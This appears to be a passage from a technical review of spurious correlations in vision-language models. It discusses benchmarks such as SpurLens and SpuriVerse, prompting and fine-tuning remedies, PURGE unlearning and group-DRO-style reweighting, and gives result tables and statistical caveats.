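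*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) uses a design that could detect a joint cue. It tests models that take images and sound, and uses "cross-modal shortcut" differently, to mean relying on the image when the question is about the sound. The researchers swap the image, the sound or both, then measure the average effect of each swap and the interaction, which is how much the effect of one swap depends on the other input.

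In the racket example, swapping the question would change the answer from "yes" to "no" with one picture and from "no" to "yes" with the other, so the average effect would be zero and the interaction large. But a large interaction does not prove that a model is using a shortcut, because a model that answers properly also has to combine the question with the image. Distinguishing a shortcut from proper answering requires pictures such as the man in the shop, where the usual combination leads to the wrong answer.

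## Models that answer in free text

Most of the VQA models above chose from a fixed list of common answers. Generative vision-language models have no such list, so the number of possible groups has no limit. They can also make more kinds of errors. A model describing a street may misname an object or hallucinate one that is not there, such as a fire hydrant. Developers often do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot count how often hydrants and streets appear together in it and have to infer the correlation from the model's answers.

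### What a worst group could mean

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, get back to something like the groups of Waterbirds by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a fire hydrant. For one object and one cue there are then four groups, depending on which of the two are in the picture. The procedure finds the cue automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road, and filters out unsuitable ones.
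2. An object detector ranks the images by how clearly they show each cue.
3. The model under test answers three wordings of the question for the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking.
4. The cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers becomes the spurious cue for that object.

The shortcut is cross-modal because the word "hydrant" and the road are both needed to produce a "yes". The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on COCO photographs, averaged over object classes. The last two columns show 100% minus the rate of false "yes" answers, and their cues can differ from those in the first two columns.

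| Model | Object with cue | Object without cue | Cue without object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 96.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 88.8 | 98.6 |

Four of the models do worst when an object appears without its usual cue, while LLaVA does worst when the cue appears without the object. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026, still relies on such cues. On a set of ImageNet classes, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.3% without the cue, and its rate of false "yes" answers rose from 1.9% to 18.8% with the cue.

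Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. If a model is right 90% of the time whatever the cue, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 50 images has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the largest of 20 independent differences averages about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and found evidence that they are more than noise, but the true effects are probably smaller than the measured ones.

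Someone has to choose the object, cue and yes-or-no question that define these groups. Combining COCO's 80 object classes with 32 cues each would give 10,240 groups, none of which covers questions about colours, numbers or actions. Other researchers define groups differently. *ProMix* (2026) applies group DRO to a model that controls robots from images and instructions, and treats each source of training data as a group. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) takes the worst case over groups and quality measures together, which suits a text model whose answers can be accurate but incomplete. A developer who reports worst-group accuracy for a generative model therefore has to say who chose the groups and how.

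### Asking the model to ignore the cue

The easiest remedy to try with a generative model is changing the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies on three models, and the gap remained under all of them. Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its false "yes" answers on images with the cue from 9.5% to 16.4%. Asking it to describe the image first lowered them to 4.0%, but its recognition of objects without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. Describing the image first seems to have made the model less likely to answer "yes" in general, without improving its ability to tell whether an object was present. Even naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not close the gap.

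*MM-SpuBench* (2024) found that prompting had mixed effects on a harder kind of question. Its 2,400 multiple-choice questions cover nine kinds of spurious cue, including background, colour and unusual viewing angles. When the researchers told each model which kind of cue to expect and asked it to reason before answering, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 58.1% to 47.9%.

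The benchmark measures reliance on cues only indirectly. The researchers chose images that a CLIP model had misclassified, and did not pair them with similar images that lack the cue. A low score may therefore reflect hard images or questions rather than reliance on the cue. InstructBLIP scored 22.6% on questions with four options, where chance is 25%, so it was probably guessing. GPT-4V had the highest score without extra prompting, 80.9%, but it also wrote the questions.

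### SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors that a model had actually made. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds.) They built the benchmark in five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o judged which of these errors a spurious correlation could explain, and proposed the misleading feature. This left 1,717 questions. Human annotators accepted 194 of them.
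3. For each question, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. If the question is about the weather and an umbrella suggests rain, both scenes are sunny but only one has an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. A question stayed if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the misleading feature.

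The result is 124 kinds of spurious correlation. Each has its original question and ten synthetic pictures with the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

The paired pictures are the benchmark's main strength, because they test whether the feature causes the error, but ten pictures per scene is a small sample. If a model were right half the time with or without the umbrella, it would show a 30-point drop by luck in 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about 34%. Since 64% of the questions passed, the feature clearly mattered for many of them, though some of the 124 may have passed by luck.

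Some of the errors also fit the term "spurious correlation" only loosely. In the largest category, 37% of the cases, the model answers about the most prominent thing in the picture. For instance, it describes a person jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. This weakness can occur without any statistical link between a feature and an answer.

The researchers tested 15 models. Accuracies for six of them, in percent, from the conference version of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*:

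| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The best score on the original questions was 35.0%, which is below chance. (The abstract of the June 2025 preprint gave 37.1%.) Scores below chance are expected when questions are chosen because a strong model picked a tempting wrong answer. GPT-4o, whose errors were used to choose the questions, scored 17.3% on the originals, the lowest of all 15 models, but had the third-highest score on the new pictures. Its low score on the originals therefore mostly reflects how the questions were chosen. This selection also lowers the other models' scores, to the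 extent that they make the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks, so they differ from the selected ones in general difficulty as well as in misleading features. The gap of 40 to 65 points between the two sets is therefore larger than the effect of the features alone. The benchmark also provides little evidence of how common such errors are. Of GPT-4o's errors, 1.1% passed every filter, but the filters would have removed many real cases, including any that GPT-4o did not recognise as spurious.

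Nobody appears to have published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026, so the results may not describe current models.

Prompting helped more here than in *SpurLens*. Warning the models about spurious features and telling them to describe those features before answering raised accuracy on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points. GPT-4o would probably have improved with almost any change of prompt, since it had got the original questions wrong under their original wording, but this explains Qwen's improvement less well.

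### Fine-tuning on varied counterexamples

Yang, Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 80% of the 124 kinds of correlation, including a part for validation, and tested them on the other 20%. They repeated this with five different splits. Accuracies, in percent:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
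|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on synthetic images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on correlations it had not seen in training. The test questions in the first and third columns use the original photographs, so the gain carried over to real images.

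This training used whole images, with no masks, boxes or separate loss for each region, so it counts against the view that only region-level correction can work. In every training image, the shortcut gave the wrong answer, as it does for a landbird on water in Waterbirds. The researchers could build this set because they had already identified the misleading features, but they did not have to tell the model where in the image those features were.

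Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, but the models may also have learned to reject the tempting answer, as models did on VQA-CP. The chance level of 40.7% matches a test with 78 two-option questions and 46 four-option questions. On such a test, a model that always rejected the tempting answer and chose at random among the others would score about 75%, close to Qwen's 78.4%. The loss of 14 points on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right, fits this explanation. But Qwen still answered 67.2% of the ordinary questions correctly, so it did not always reject the tempting answer. Testing the fine-tuned models on the paired pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

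### Unlearning the link between object and background

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, which fine-tunes a model to stop inferring objects from their surroundings. It uses a retain set of examples on which the model should keep its answer, and a forget set on which it should give its answer up. The researchers compared three ways to build these sets:

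- PURGE-D masks images, so that the retain set shows objects alone and the forget set shows backgrounds alone.
- PURGE-H sorts examples by the model's behaviour. It retains correct answers and forgets missed objects and hallucinations.
- PURGE-M uses the four groups from *SpurLens*. It retains "yes" for objects without their cue and forgets "yes" for cues without their object.

The most successful loss compares the probability $P_\theta$ of an answer *y* with its probability $P_0$ before unlearning:

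$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\log P_\theta(y)\;+\;\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y)}{P_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here λ controls the strength of forgetting, and β controls the sharpness of the penalty. With β = 1, the last logarithm starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once the unwanted answer is a tenth as likely as before, so this term has less effect on training as the model forgets. A simpler loss that minimises $\log P_\theta(y)$ on the forget set has no lower limit, and can keep changing the model after it has forgotten the answer.

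Results for PURGE-M with this loss, in percent:

| Model | Worst of four groups, before → after | MM-SpuBench, before → after | Captions with an invented object, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.0 → 60.1 | 59.7 → 71.9 | 41.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3 → 62.8 | 73.8 → 88.7 | 32.4 → 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5 → 59.2 | 60.1 → 64.3 | 36.2 → 20.7 |

Captioning is the only one of these three tests in which the models write freely. The improvement there is large, although a model can also invent fewer objects by mentioning fewer. Another table in the paper gives LLaVA's final score on MM-SpuBench as 78.3%, whereas *MM-SpuBench* itself reports only 32.6% for a LLaVA-1.6 of the same size without unlearning. The underlying language model or the prompt may differ, but the absolute scores still warrant caution.

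The baselines are weak. For the four-group test, the paper lists RaVL at 40.8%, the figure Varma and colleagues reported for CLIP on their own COCO tasks, so it probably comes from a different test. The paper compares group DRO with PURGE only on CLIP and Waterbirds, where group DRO scores 73.7% in the worst group and PURGE-M 79.6%. The group DRO figure matches the one in Yang, Nushi and colleagues' 2023 experiments. For the generative models, the paper also omits a baseline of ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, with the correct answer, "no", for the forget set. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the unlearning loss and how much from the choice of images.

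PURGE's variants share a loss, which makes them useful for comparing masked and whole images. PURGE-M uses a detector to sort images into groups but trains on whole images, while PURGE-D trains on masked ones. PURGE-M beat PURGE-D on MM-SpuBench and in the caption test for all three models. PURGE-D did better when the object was absent and only its usual surroundings remained, with hallucination rates of 12% to 16%, compared with 20% to 23% for PURGE-M. The training images also differ in content, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of masking, but whole images were enough for most of the gains.

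### Trials of group DRO and reweighting

In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) report what appears to be the only direct test of group DRO on generative vision-language models. They write that group DRO cannot be applied directly to open-ended reasoning because it was designed for prediction models, so they combined it with reinforcement learning to use it as a baseline.

For each medical image, the model writes several diagnoses with explanations. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The score of each answer is

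$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that image. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Group weights can multiply these scores, so the method needs no list of possible sentences, only a way to grade the final answer.

The model was QoQ-Med3-8B, and the groups were based on demographics such as age and sex. Adding group DRO narrowed one gap in error rates between groups from 10.4 to 7.0, but widened the gap in predictive parity, which compares how often a positive diagnosis is right, from 16.6 to 25.2. Resampling narrowed the first gap to 6.8 but widened the second to 32.2, and it also widened the largest accuracy gap between groups from 10.1 to 11.4 points.

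Dai and colleagues' own method, EQPO, divides a group's scores by $\sqrt{N}\,\bar r$, where *N* is the group's size and $\bar r$ is now its average reward. If one group is 100 times as large as another and their rewards are equal, this raises the smaller group's share of the training signal from about 1% to 9%. On the same model, EQPO reduced the spread of F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) across groups by 43.9% compared with unweighted reinforcement learning.

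All these weights have a limit similar to group DRO's problem with networks that fit their training data perfectly. If every answer to a question is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and a larger weight cannot change it. The hardest cases in a rare group may therefore contribute nothing to training. The trial also measures fairness between patients, and a gap between age groups does not necessarily come from a spurious correlation.

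Results from related settings are somewhat more encouraging. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested group DRO on a text-only model solving mathematics problems. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 37.7%, and to 39.6% with a correction that kept the weight from concentrating on a few groups. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) trained a vision-language model to narrow accuracy gaps between demographic groups, but the model returned one of two classes, so it behaved like an ordinary classifier.

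No published study appears to have tested last-layer retraining on a generative vision-language model. The method refits a classifier's last layer on a small, balanced set of examples from two classes. This has no obvious equivalent in a generative model, whose last layer scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In the closest experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a vision encoder, without the language model. The classifiers' recognition rate for objects was about 6 points higher when the cue was present, a gap similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. Changing the mix of training images altered the gap but did not remove it. Part of the bias therefore probably arises before the language model processes the image.

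### Associations nobody anticipated

Most of these remedies depend on a cue that a person or GPT-4 has thought of. *SPELUNKA*, from October 2026, takes its candidates from image captions instead. For a query such as "person", it ranks a set of images by how well the model matches them to the query, then compares how often each captioned feature appears among the top images and in the whole set. If the difference is Δ, and the captioning model mentions the feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that do not, the expected measured difference is

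$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta$$

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true excess of 20 points is measured as 14 points. The measured excess has the correct sign as long as α is larger than β. Both results assume that α and β are the same among the top images as elsewhere, which could be false if the captioning model shares the associations of the model being examined.

For the query "person", the AIMv2 model over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3 points in a collection of face photographs. Fourteen of the 15 such associations that could be checked in a second collection had the same direction there. On Waterbirds, the captions often mentioned water and trees. This confirms that the method can detect backgrounds, but frequent mentions alone do not show that a model relies on those backgrounds.

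These tests used CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP, which ranked images and did not write answers. A developer could probably adapt the method to a generative model by ranking images by the model's probability of answering "yes", though this would again reduce free text to a yes-or-no question. As with RaVL, a person would still have to decide which associations are spurious.
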